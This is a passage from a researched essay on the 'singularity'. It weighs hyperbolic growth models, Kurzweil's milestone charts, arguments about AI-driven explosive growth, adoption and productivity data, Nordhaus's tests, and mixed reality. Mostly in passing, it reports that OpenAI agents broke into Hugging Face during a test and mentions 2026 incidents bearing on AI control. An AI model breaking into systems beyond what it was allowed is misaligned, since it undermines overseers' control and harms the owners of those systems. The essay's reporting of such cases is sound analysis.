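He also used data up to 1960 to estimate how strongly growth responded to population size. Roodman's 2020 technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports the result as an exponent of 1.22, where 1 would give the equation above. But models that link population and technology don't always produce a singularity. Roodman points out that an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee, on which Kremer built, also links the two, yet its solutions are double exponentials, which stay finite at every date.

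Kremer's account can also explain why the curve stopped fitting, which von Foerster's formula could not. The loop works only if extra output leads to extra people. This stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. One explanation Roodman cites is that better technology made skills more valuable, so parents spent more on educating each child.

### A median date of 2047

Economic output kept growing quickly after population growth slowed, so it might have kept to the old pattern. Roodman, who did this work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a series for world output that starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He then fitted a stochastic model, meaning one that includes random shocks. In such a model a plague or a lucky invention changes everything that follows. Its informal version is:

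growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s is a constant, and δ covers steady gains or losses such as wear and tear. B measures how much growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the first term by about 1.5.

He had hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. But in the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is only about 1 in 10^69. In projections starting from 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

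Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and he tested where the model goes wrong. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, real output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, and all four since 1990 were surprisingly low. If the model were right, its errors would not come in runs like this. The recent errors are also large. On a smooth curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, the economy should have grown by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. The range of 16 years doesn't account for this problem, because it assumes that the equation has the right form.

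The equation has some basis in economics. Roodman describes an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and twice the technology doubles it again, to 4. If the next generation adds 4 units to each, there are 6 of each and output is 36. The generation after that adds 36 to each, which gives 42 of each and an output of 1,764. Over the three generations, output grows by factors of 4, 9 and 49.

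Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy. Roodman finds that assumption implausible because richer societies spend more on research. But output per person in the United States has grown steadily at about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, which his model doesn't predict.

The forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation of why growth sped up for millennia and then stopped speeding up after about 1880. If ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. On this view, growth can accelerate only while more output leads to more people. More education could substitute for more people, and Roodman's model with several inputs allows for this, but a society can't keep doubling the years that people spend in school.

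He concludes from the infinity that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He also notes that innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinity but still allows output to become enormous.

### Separate eras instead of one curve

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson explains the same history with a series of exponentials instead of a hyperbola. In his account, the world economy grew at a steady exponential rate in each of three eras (hunting, farming and industry), and much faster in each new era than in the last.

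A sum of exponentials can produce such a change without warning. Suppose one part of an economy starts at 1,000 and doubles every century, while another starts at 1 and doubles every decade. After 50 years the fast part is still only 2 per cent of the total, and the economy appears to grow at its old pace. After 111 years the two parts are equal. After 150 years the fast part makes up 92 per cent, and the whole economy doubles almost every decade, although its size has never jumped.

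Hanson's account fits the steadiness of modern growth better than Roodman's, because Hanson expects steady growth within an era. If growth followed a hyperbola, it should speed up a little with every doubling, so two centuries of constant growth are evidence against that pattern. On Hanson's view, we can infer little from those two centuries about when the next era will begin. His account also leads to a different forecast, since Roodman reports that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, the economy would double in a matter of days.

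That forecast rests on only two transitions between three eras, which are too few to estimate reliably how large a third transition would be or whether it will happen. Roodman points out that a long series of such transitions, each faster and sooner than the last, would itself approach a singularity. The two accounts could therefore be hard to tell apart over a very long history, though they differ a great deal over the next few decades.

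### How good are the ancient numbers?

The choice between these curves depends heavily on the data from thousands of years ago, which are the weakest. Many researchers use population figures from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom Roodman quotes as saying that they had not "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For still earlier periods, Kremer used estimates by Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) objects that Deevey never published these in a peer-reviewed journal and cited no other sources for them.

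Estimates of ancient output add little independent evidence. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard guess at bare subsistence. Since most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, the output series before then is largely the population series converted to dollars. Hanson's data come from the economist Brad DeLong, who filled a long gap by applying a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950. That part of the series assumes the modern pattern held earlier, so it can hardly be used to test whether it did.

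The problem also appears in the first rows of the table, where the estimated population grows by 56 per cent between the years 1 and 1000, while under von Foerster's formula it nearly doubles. The formula's fit can look excellent on a logarithmic chart, even though it is wrong by almost half in the year 1.

Researchers disagree about whether these numbers are hyperbolic at all. A simple check is to plot 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola with an exponent of 1 into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Yakovenko used this method and found a hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. He describes growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE as roughly exponential, and growth from 3000 BCE to 1700 as faster than exponential but much slower than after 1700. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Explaining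 the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) claims instead that growth was hyperbolic for two million years, apart from a few interruptions. Its fit requires three separate stages, and many kinds of curve would fit the data with enough stages.

Even where the data are good, they don't determine what comes next. Yakovenko fitted a second formula that is almost identical to the hyperbola before 2000 but peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then declines. The same three centuries of data therefore fit both a curve that goes to infinity and one that turns downwards at the same date. The peak is also a forecast from curve-fitting, and could fail just as von Foerster's forecast did.

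### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known long-run charts show the timing of events instead of population or economic output. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks from billions of years to a few decades or less. Critics said he had picked events that suited him, so he also plotted fifteen lists from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found a similar trend.

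The choice of milestones can still determine the result. Roodman describes an early example by François Meyer, who in 1947 listed four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 0.4 times the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many upswings would occur before about 2183. Without the debatable upswing in 1100, the gaps are 3,950 and 2,300 years, which moves the singularity to about the year 4950, more than 2,700 years later.

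Using many lists reduces the influence of any one author, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. People remember and record recent events in more detail. An author might unintentionally pick milestones 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago. The gap after each milestone would be half its age, so the points would form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. An author with the same habit in the year 1500 would have drawn the same line and concluded that history was accelerating towards a climax in about 1500. Because the chart measures time back from the present, the acceleration always seems to lead to the present. Population figures don't have this particular flaw, because each person counts equally however memorable the period is.

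The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who collected several of these lists himself, accepted the milestones but disputed the curve drawn through them. He treated the milestones as equally important steps in complexity, so that shorter gaps between them meant faster change. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve, and judged that the S-curve fitted better. On that S-curve, change is fastest around the beginning of this century and slows from then on. This turning point is a "singularity" in the inflexion-point sense, and Kurzweil's trend would be the first half of the S-curve.

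Modis's S-curve, however, relies on the same subjective milestones. Any doubt about using them as evidence of endless acceleration also applies to using them as evidence that change has peaked. Even if the trend must level off eventually, a high enough limit would still allow enormous change first.

### Could AI restore the broken link?

World output now doubles in about two decades, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Another large rise in the growth rate would therefore have precedents, but the historical record doesn't show when one would happen. Von Foerster's formula fit two thousand years of population data fairly well, then became useless within a lifetime because one of the relationships behind it changed.

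Some writers think AI could restore that relationship. Li and colleagues begin their paper on the AI research loop with von Foerster's date and observe that hyperbolic growth has come back as a hypothesis about software. The blogger Scott Alexander made the connection earlier. According to a summary of Alexander's *1960* (2019), slower population growth cancelled von Foerster's singularity because economic growth no longer produced enough new researchers. AI might turn money into researchers, so that more output would again lead to more researchers, better technology and still more output.

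Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* frames the argument in terms of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other things people can produce and accumulate. If AI lets capital do the work of people, more capital yields more output, which pays for more capital. With this assumption, standard growth models usually predict explosive growth. The new loop could also run much faster than the old one because AI systems that do research wouldn't need twenty years to grow up, although building chips and power stations would still take time.

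The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* replies that such results depend on a "knife edge". Once AI has replaced all labour, output in a simple model depends on capital raised to some power. If the power is below 1, growth gradually slows, and if it is above 1, output goes to infinity. This is a strong objection to predicting a mathematical singularity, but a weaker one to expecting a burst of rapid growth. With a power of 0.9, the growth rate falls by about 7 per cent each time capital doubles, so it would take ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, for the growth rate to halve.

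The argument depends more on the assumption that AI replaces all labour. If people must still do some essential part of research or production, the number of people available limits overall progress, just as the slow task limits the ten-task project. The argument also assumes that the owners of AI will spend a large share of the gains on more research, and that the extra researchers will more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

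History can't show whether these conditions hold, because the additional researchers in Kremer's model were always people, whose different upbringings and experiences gave them different ideas. A million copies of one AI model may work much faster than a million people, but they could also have many of the same ideas. Doubling the copies would then add less to technology than doubling the population once did.

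## Is society changing at the speed the word implies?

The figures do not yet show society changing that fast. By the social definition, a singularity would change work, institutions and daily life as much in a few years as they used to change in a generation. People have taken up AI quickly, but output and productivity are growing at roughly their usual rates, and few employers have reorganized their work around it. The main dispute is whether such a transition has started but is not yet visible in the figures, or whether the slow change so far is a sign of how long it will take.

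### Four steps with different speeds

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society about as gradually as electricity or the Internet did. They divide the path from a technical advance to its social effects into four steps, which Narayanan illustrates with examples in slides of the same title. The first is the invention of a method, such as the large language model. The second is a product built on that method, such as an AI code editor. The third is early adoption, when individuals start using the product, for instance to make simple apps. The last is adaptation, when people and organisations change what they do in response to the technology.

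Narayanan and Kapoor recall that electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

So we can learn little about the other steps by measuring one. METR's time horizons measure the first step, but the social definition of a singularity is mostly about the last.

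### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse think AI will probably shorten the early steps, fitting a century of technical progress into less than a decade.

Their argument starts from the world's total research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the intellectual work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work humans can do. They break part of this growth into three factors. The computing power used in notable training runs has risen about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements made after the initial training add perhaps another threefold. Together, these make the best models improve as if computing power for training were growing more than thirtyfold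 a year. The figure for improvements after training is an informal estimate from Anthropic, and the figure for computing power is uncertain too, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022 to 2024.

While AI does only a small part of the world's research, even rapid growth in its contribution hardly affects the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 5 per cent a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold a year. The total rises from 101 to 115 after one year, 210 after two and about 1,116 after three, so someone judging by the first year alone would not expect the later increases.

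The example assumes that a unit of AI effort can replace a unit of human effort anywhere in research. If some tasks still need people, the slow links that Jones and Tonetti describe limit overall progress. Ten times the effort also brings less than ten times the progress if ideas are getting harder to find. For a related reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and slower gains where experiments are expensive or slow, as in drug development.

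To convey the pace, they imagine the inventions and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not think or learn any faster, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

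Institutions would not speed up much either. During the Covid pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore predict that technology will advance quickly while decisions remain slow, which would not amount to society changing ten times as fast.

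### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same slowness but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect AI's effects to unfold "on the timescale of decades" because a technology's benefits and risks come from its use, and three things slow that use. Where mistakes can kill or ruin people, as in medicine, users need to establish that a system is safe before relying on it. Institutions have laws, contracts and habits that software updates can't change. And people learn what a tool is good for mainly by using it.

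*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, points to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems this causes. It predicts that AI's impacts would be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so the release of a disappointing or brilliant model should not change anyone's mind about the prediction. It gives little attention to recursive self-improvement for the same reason, since an AI system can improve its own design without changing aviation law.

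This explains the last step well but the third less convincingly, because developers can remove some barriers to learning by changing the product. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after companies released them. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A capable enough agent might similarly do much of the work of integrating itself into a company's systems, but it could not remove the barriers created by a licensing law or a trade union agreement.

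Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arrive with deployment also has exceptions. A weapon can change history with a single user, as the atomic bomb did within three years of the start of the project. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the break-in did not depend on customers adopting them. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger argument about jobs and economic growth than about weapons or loss of control. On control, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can keep AI in check without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The incidents of 2026 make that argument harder to accept.

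### Replies, and two readings of 2026

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But oliviahelens says it doesn't follow from gradual early effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. As in the invented example of research effort, a process can look ordinary for years and then stop being so, which means a record from those years fits both accounts.

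Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that they hardly discuss recursive self-improvement, which he considers central. He also disputed their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. He saw no reason why evolution would have brought human abilities close to the maximum. They replied that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, so people who use AI will improve too.

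New evidence on persuasion favours Alexander. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes the prediction look weak but doesn't quite refute it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests.

When asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025. In their view, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic belongs to the first step and doesn't change the forecast for society. But it is also what MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect to see at the beginning of a compressed century. Data on the later steps are therefore more useful for judging between the two views than another impressive model.

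### How widely and how deeply people use AI

The broadest figures on AI use are the most impressive. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about a tenth of the world's population, less than three years after its release. But a weekly user may have asked only one question, so the figure measures how many people use ChatGPT, not how much they rely on it.

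*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses AI. If the share followed an S-curve from there at the same underlying rate, it would reach 80 per cent in about seven years. That would be fast compared with the adoption of electricity, but it would complete only the third step.

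Surveys of individuals show that much of the use is shallow. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports an estimate that generative AI use in the United States had reached 36 per cent by the end of 2025, up from about 30 per cent a year earlier. Only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day. The share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent by mid-2025. If AI raised output in those hours by a quarter, total output would be about 1.4 per cent higher. This useful gain would happen only once, and growth would then return to its normal rate unless the share of hours or the gain within them kept rising.

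### What the extra work adds up to

AI's effects should appear first in software, since the models write code well and programmers adopted them early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the highest figure, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Testing, design and deciding what to build probably account for much of the difference. Some of the extra code may also be of little use, and users have limited time to try new programs.

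Large companies show a similar gap. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. That share includes firms reporting even a small effect, and it relies on managers' own reports. Profits are also an imperfect measure of benefit, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers.

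Employment has changed most for people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement". The gap is confined to the youngest workers, which suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners more than they are replacing experienced staff. The effect is large for such a new technology, but firms can also cut entry-level hiring after overhiring, and such cuts take years to transform an occupation.

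### Has productivity taken off?

In February, Fortune (2026) reported the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that a "productivity revival" was under way and was a wake-up call to prepare for economic transformation. It also quoted Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who observed that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Brown attributed earlier job cuts to overhiring in the pandemic, but noted that the cuts had continued through a boom and concluded that AI was contributing a lot. Rising output from fewer workers means higher productivity in that industry, but the figures don't show how much of the gain came from AI.

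Brynjolfsson has long argued that productivity follows a J-curve after a major invention. Firms first spend heavily on training and reorganisation. The statistics include this spending as a cost but leave out what it builds, so measured productivity looks weak until the investment pays off. Electricity fits this pattern. But people can use the theory to excuse disappointing figures for a long time, so it needs a date by which the rise should be visible.

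Brynjolfsson also directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose own monitoring is more cautious. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated on 1 July 2026, reports that growth in labour productivity "shows no break from recent levels" and that output growth is around its historical average. The two assessments are compatible, because a good year can be the start of a revival and still be within the range of ordinary good years.

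### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Stanford tracker updates tests that Nordhaus designed to detect a singularity in economic data. His theory depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital (computers and software) can replace labour and other inputs. If it is below 1, cheaper computing eventually stops affecting growth, which is limited by whatever computers cannot replace. If it is above 1, firms use more and more information capital, and growth speeds up. In his example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it to none removes the human limit.

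Once capital does nearly all the work, output in his model is Y = c · A · K, where K is the capital stock, A its quality and c a constant. If A improves at a steady rate h, and people invest a share s of output, then:

growth rate of Y = h + s · (Y/K) − δ

Here δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Y/K equals c · A, so it grows exponentially, and so does the middle term of the growth rate. Output therefore grows doubly exponentially, like Kurzweil's curve, so this economic singularity involves no mathematical singularity.

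In a simulation with h at 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth is "off the charts" after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but wages still grow faster and faster because total income grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks. Nordhaus sets the practical threshold at economic growth of 20 per cent a year, which would double output in under four years.

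He derived six tests from the model. The third column below gives the results in his 2017 manuscript, and the last gives the Stanford ratings for July 2026.

| Test | Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Not tracked, because it is hard to estimate promptly |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
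| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 per cent | Weakly positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital relative to output | Rises, and ever faster | Negative: slowly falling | Dropped, because it could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100 per cent | Weakly positive | Mild to strong evidence on three related measures |
| Unmeasured productivity | Hidden gains appear in other industries | Negative | Not yet tracked |

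Two of Nordhaus's tests were weakly positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous. Even the positive ones implied a distant date. Capital's share of income was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would not reach 80 per cent, the level at which growth in his simulation passes 20 per cent a year, until around 2100. When he published the article in 2021, Nordhaus still concluded that the singularity was not near. Other counts circulate because he revised the tests, and Futurism reported two out of seven for an early version.

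The Stanford researchers keep three of his tests and add measures such as interest rates and electricity generation. Of their 12 indicators, two show strong evidence of transformation, four show mild evidence and six show neither. In another version of the tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab classes interest rates as neutral too, which leaves three mild ratings. Six indicators reach "mild" or higher in the first version, whereas about two or three would do so by chance if the indicators were independent and nothing had changed. However, several measure nearly the same thing. The method also compares recent values with their 2010 level, so an old upward trend can earn a high rating by continuing, and both "strong" indicators are described as continuing trends of this kind. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

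Newer data have not reversed any of the results that can still be checked. The shares that were rising are still rising, and productivity growth remains in line with its past. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil accepted in 2024 that slow measured productivity growth was a difficulty for his thesis.

The tests describe the present better than they rule out a break. A date of 2100 assumes that capital's share keeps rising at the same pace, which an intelligence explosion would change. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the blow-up comes even though AI has automated very little work outside software research. Economy-wide statistics might give little warning of a process that starts in such a small part of the economy.

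### What a faster transition would look like

Electrification took around forty years to show up clearly in productivity. To count as faster, the present transition would have to produce changes on roughly the following scale within ten or fifteen years. The exact thresholds are judgement calls, and no figure available for 2026 reaches them.

- **Productivity:** output per hour grows by 5 per cent or more a year for several years, outside a recovery from recession. At the long-run American rate of 1.7 per cent, output per person doubles every 41 years. At 5 per cent it would double every 14.
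- **Working time:** the share of work hours involving AI rises from about 6 per cent to more than half, and employers hand over whole processes as well as single tasks.
- **Results:** software releases, downloads and company profits rise in step with the amount of work AI does.
- **Jobs:** employment falls in exposed occupations at every age while their output grows, or large new occupations appear within a few years.
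- **Income:** capital's share rises by around two percentage points a year. At that rate it would go from about 40 to 80 per cent in twenty years, not eighty-five.
- **Institutions:** regulators, courts and schools rewrite their rules in months where they used to take years.

The last item on the list may be the hardest to fulfil, since MacAskill and Moorhouse and their critics all expect institutions to lag. If everything else on the list happened but institutions did not keep up, people would live through the transition under rules written for the previous economy.

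## What does mixed reality have to do with a singularity?

Mixed reality is mainly a way of using AI, and how fast it advances depends largely on progress in AI. Mixed reality could contribute to a social transition if people came to wear digital displays all day, but it has no strong feedback loop of its own. Headset sales are falling, and nearly all the smart glasses that sell well have no display.

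### From augmented to virtual reality

In 1994 the researchers Paul Milgram and Fumio Kishino arranged displays along a continuum. It runs from the physical world with nothing added to virtual reality (VR), which surrounds the user with a computer-generated scene. Augmented reality (AR) is nearer the physical end. It adds digital objects, such as an arrow on the pavement, to a view of the real world. A mostly digital scene that includes the user's real hands would be nearer the virtual end. Milgram and Kishino used "mixed reality" for everything between the two ends. The industry now often calls the whole range extended reality, or XR.

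AI lets these devices recognise their surroundings, so that a digital cup can stand on a real table. It can also generate scenes that artists would otherwise model by hand. The World Economic Forum's *Immersive technology, blockchain and AI are converging* gives the examples of VR lessons that adapt to a pupil's pace and three-dimensional views of a patient's anatomy during surgery. AI also provides an assistant that sees and hears what the wearer does, so a mechanic could look at an engine and ask which bolt to loosen. The answer can come through a small speaker, so the assistant doesn't need a display.

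### Ericsson's "reality explosion"

*What if the tech singularity is a reality explosion?*, a 2020 blog post by Michael Björn, a researcher at the telecoms company Ericsson, makes the most direct link between mixed reality and the singularity. Björn imagines a city centre where some buildings are digital and others physical, and people neither know nor care which is which. Beyond that point, he suggests, nobody could predict anything, because reality could be anything imaginable. He thinks AI might cause this well before it is powerful enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

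The date of 2030 comes from a consumer survey. According to Ericsson's *10 Hot Consumer Trends 2030*, half the respondents thought the difference between physical and digital reality would be almost completely gone by then. More than seven in ten expected VR game worlds to look indistinguishable from physical reality. Ericsson questioned 7,608 people online in 15 large cities in October 2019. All of them used AR, VR or virtual assistants regularly or intended to, and Ericsson estimated that they represented 46 million of the 248 million people in those cities. The survey therefore measures the expectations of enthusiasts, who had no special knowledge of how fast displays could improve.

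Björn himself found it hard to believe that cities would look like that in ten years. He had spent more than 2,000 hours in VR and gave examples of where the illusion still failed. In one game, a spear bends like rubber when the player pushes it against an opponent, because the software can't stop the player's real hands. Another game pushes the player's digital body back instead, which made him feel sick. He concluded that sharper displays, lighter headsets and special gloves would not solve this, and that devices would have to handle muscle impulses and nerve signals.

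Even a perfect illusion would not create a prediction horizon in Vinge's sense. Someone who mistakes a digital building for a real one can still forecast elections, prices or the weather as well as before, because the error is one of perception. The building's owner would also know which kind it is, and anyone who tried to take shelter in it would find out. Convincing fakes could make forecasting harder by corrupting the evidence people rely on, but they could do so without mixed reality or superhuman intelligence.

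Björn also mentions a "runaway combinatorial effect" if AR and VR connect with fast networks, brain interfaces and other advances. Combining technologies can greatly increase what a device can do, but the effect would be runaway only if the combined device sped up the next round of inventions, and he doesn't explain how it would. His proposal fits the social definition of a singularity better, since daily life would certainly change if people lived partly among virtual objects.

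### Glasses as human enhancement

Another link is Vinge's idea that computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhuman. Kurzweil likewise expects human thinking to merge with technology. Mixed-reality glasses are a mild version of this, because they bring the computer closer to the senses but leave it outside the skull.

Louis Rosenberg has worked on such devices since the early 1990s. In the Voices of VR interview *"Our Next Reality" Book Debates Future of XR + AI*, he recalls that people who tried VR at NASA liked it only as a quick demonstration. He then built a mixed reality system for the US Air Force that let users handle real and virtual objects together, and they were happy to use it for long periods. He now expects the combination of AI and spatial technologies to "give us superpowers".

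Björn offers a small piece of evidence that such practice carries over to the physical world. After many hours of VR table tennis, he came second in a real tournament despite not having held a real bat for 35 years. But he had played in a national league as a teenager, and his opponents were students he was advising. At most, the story shows that VR can restore or teach a useful human skill at a level far from superhuman.

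To become superhuman through glasses, a person would have to absorb and use much more of what the AI produces. A display does little to help with that, because people read about 240 words a minute. A 30,000-word analysis takes about two hours to read on a page, a phone or a pair of glasses. Glasses save the seconds it takes to get out a phone, and they help more when both hands are busy, as in surgery. But if the AI finishes its part in a minute, the person is still the slow step, like the one unautomated task in the ten-task project.

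Kurzweil's merger avoids this limit by putting technology inside the brain. Six in ten of Ericsson's respondents expected something similar, believing that by 2030 they could think "show map" and see a map in their AR glasses. The enhancement route therefore depends much more on brain interfaces than on displays, and successful glasses would be little evidence that brain interfaces, the harder step, are close.

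### The debate in *Our Next Reality*

Rosenberg and Alvin Wang Graylin, then an executive at the headset maker HTC, wrote *Our Next Reality* (2024) as a debate about immersive technology and AI. They agree that mixed reality will become widespread, that AI is essential to its growth, and that superintelligence will eventually arrive, but they disagree about what it would do. Graylin thinks it could bring abundance without labour, and that people could willingly hand control to wise machines that feel some affinity with humans. Rosenberg calls this wishful thinking and expects a superintelligence to be ruthless and alien in unpredictable ways.

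Almost none of this disagreement depends on mixed reality. The book is therefore better evidence that people in the industry connect the two subjects than that one leads to the other. Kent Bye, the podcast's host, thought the book was strongest on the near-term uses of AI in mixed reality and much weaker on the distant future. He also objected that the debate left out other possibilities, including that superintelligence never arrives.

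The hardware matters more to Rosenberg's warnings about manipulation. An assistant in a pair of glasses could detect which shop window holds the wearer's attention, or pick up a quarrel, and adjust what it says accordingly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI already persuades people better than professional canvassers do. This extra information could make it more effective. That is a serious risk, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion and wouldn't cause one.

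### Does mixed reality speed up its own improvement?

Mixed reality would have a feedback loop like Good's only if better headsets helped engineers design still better ones, by enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. Engineers can inspect a three-dimensional model of a new headset while wearing the old one, so some feedback exists, but it is probably weak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling in the quality of headsets makes their designers 5 per cent more productive, and that the growth rate of quality rises in proportion. If β is 0.5, each doubling also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by about 1.4. The net effect is that the growth rate falls by about 26 per cent with each doubling. Progress would accelerate only if β were below about 0.07, meaning that ideas hardly got harder to find. Unlike a headset, which only helps the people doing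 the research, AI can do the research itself.

A product can also drive its own improvement by earning money for further research. These devices don't earn nearly enough to do that at Meta, their largest maker. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's hardware division, Reality Labs, lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, according to KultureGeek's *Meta Quest* (2026). It took in about ten cents for every dollar it spent. Meta could afford this because it earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the same quarter.

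Meta is now moving investment from the division to other priorities, "primarily AI", and expects the division's losses to narrow to around $15 billion in 2027, according to its third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still sees VR as the starting point for everyday glasses that merge the physical and digital worlds. But he told investors that Meta would adjust the pace of that investment and put superintelligence first, as IT之家's *Meta 调整 VR 硬件优先级* (2026) reports. The research firm IDC thinks makers of smart glasses are really competing over platforms, ecosystems and AI, according to Computer Weekly's *XR market rewriting its own rules as smart glasses use surges* (2026).

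An intelligence explosion could speed up mixed reality in turn, by helping to design better lenses and chips, but factories would still have to make them. In IT-Online's *Smart glasses redefine XR market* (2026), IDC warns that the immature supply chain may limit innovation. Glasses would probably improve later and more slowly than software.

### Could glasses feed the AI loop?

A better argument is that mixed reality could strengthen AI's feedback loop, even if mixed reality has no strong loop of its own. Glasses with cameras and microphones can record how people cook, repair machines and find their way around, and developers could use those recordings to train AI. The Internet has plenty of text but much less first-person video of ordinary work. If ten million wearers each recorded an hour a day, they would produce more than 1,100 years of video every day. The glasses might also make AI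 researchers more productive.

Such recordings would probably help most with robots, which are weak at the physical skills that LeCun says any eight-year-old has. Better robots could eventually build chip factories and power stations faster, which would ease some of the bottlenecks on AI. But the part of the loop that is speeding up now is programming and mathematics, where videos of people cooking help little. LeCun's comparison of self-driving cars with teenage learners also suggests that more recordings may not be enough.

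Wearers and bystanders may not allow recording on that scale anyway. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* reports that Meta introduced smart glasses without a camera in September 2026, amid concern about people filming women and girls without consent.

Researchers can already use AI through ordinary screens. If glasses made them 10 per cent more productive, that would be a one-time gain that didn't grow with each new model. The argument shows how mixed reality could contribute to an intelligence explosion that AI had already started, but not how it could start one.

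### Headsets fall while glasses rise

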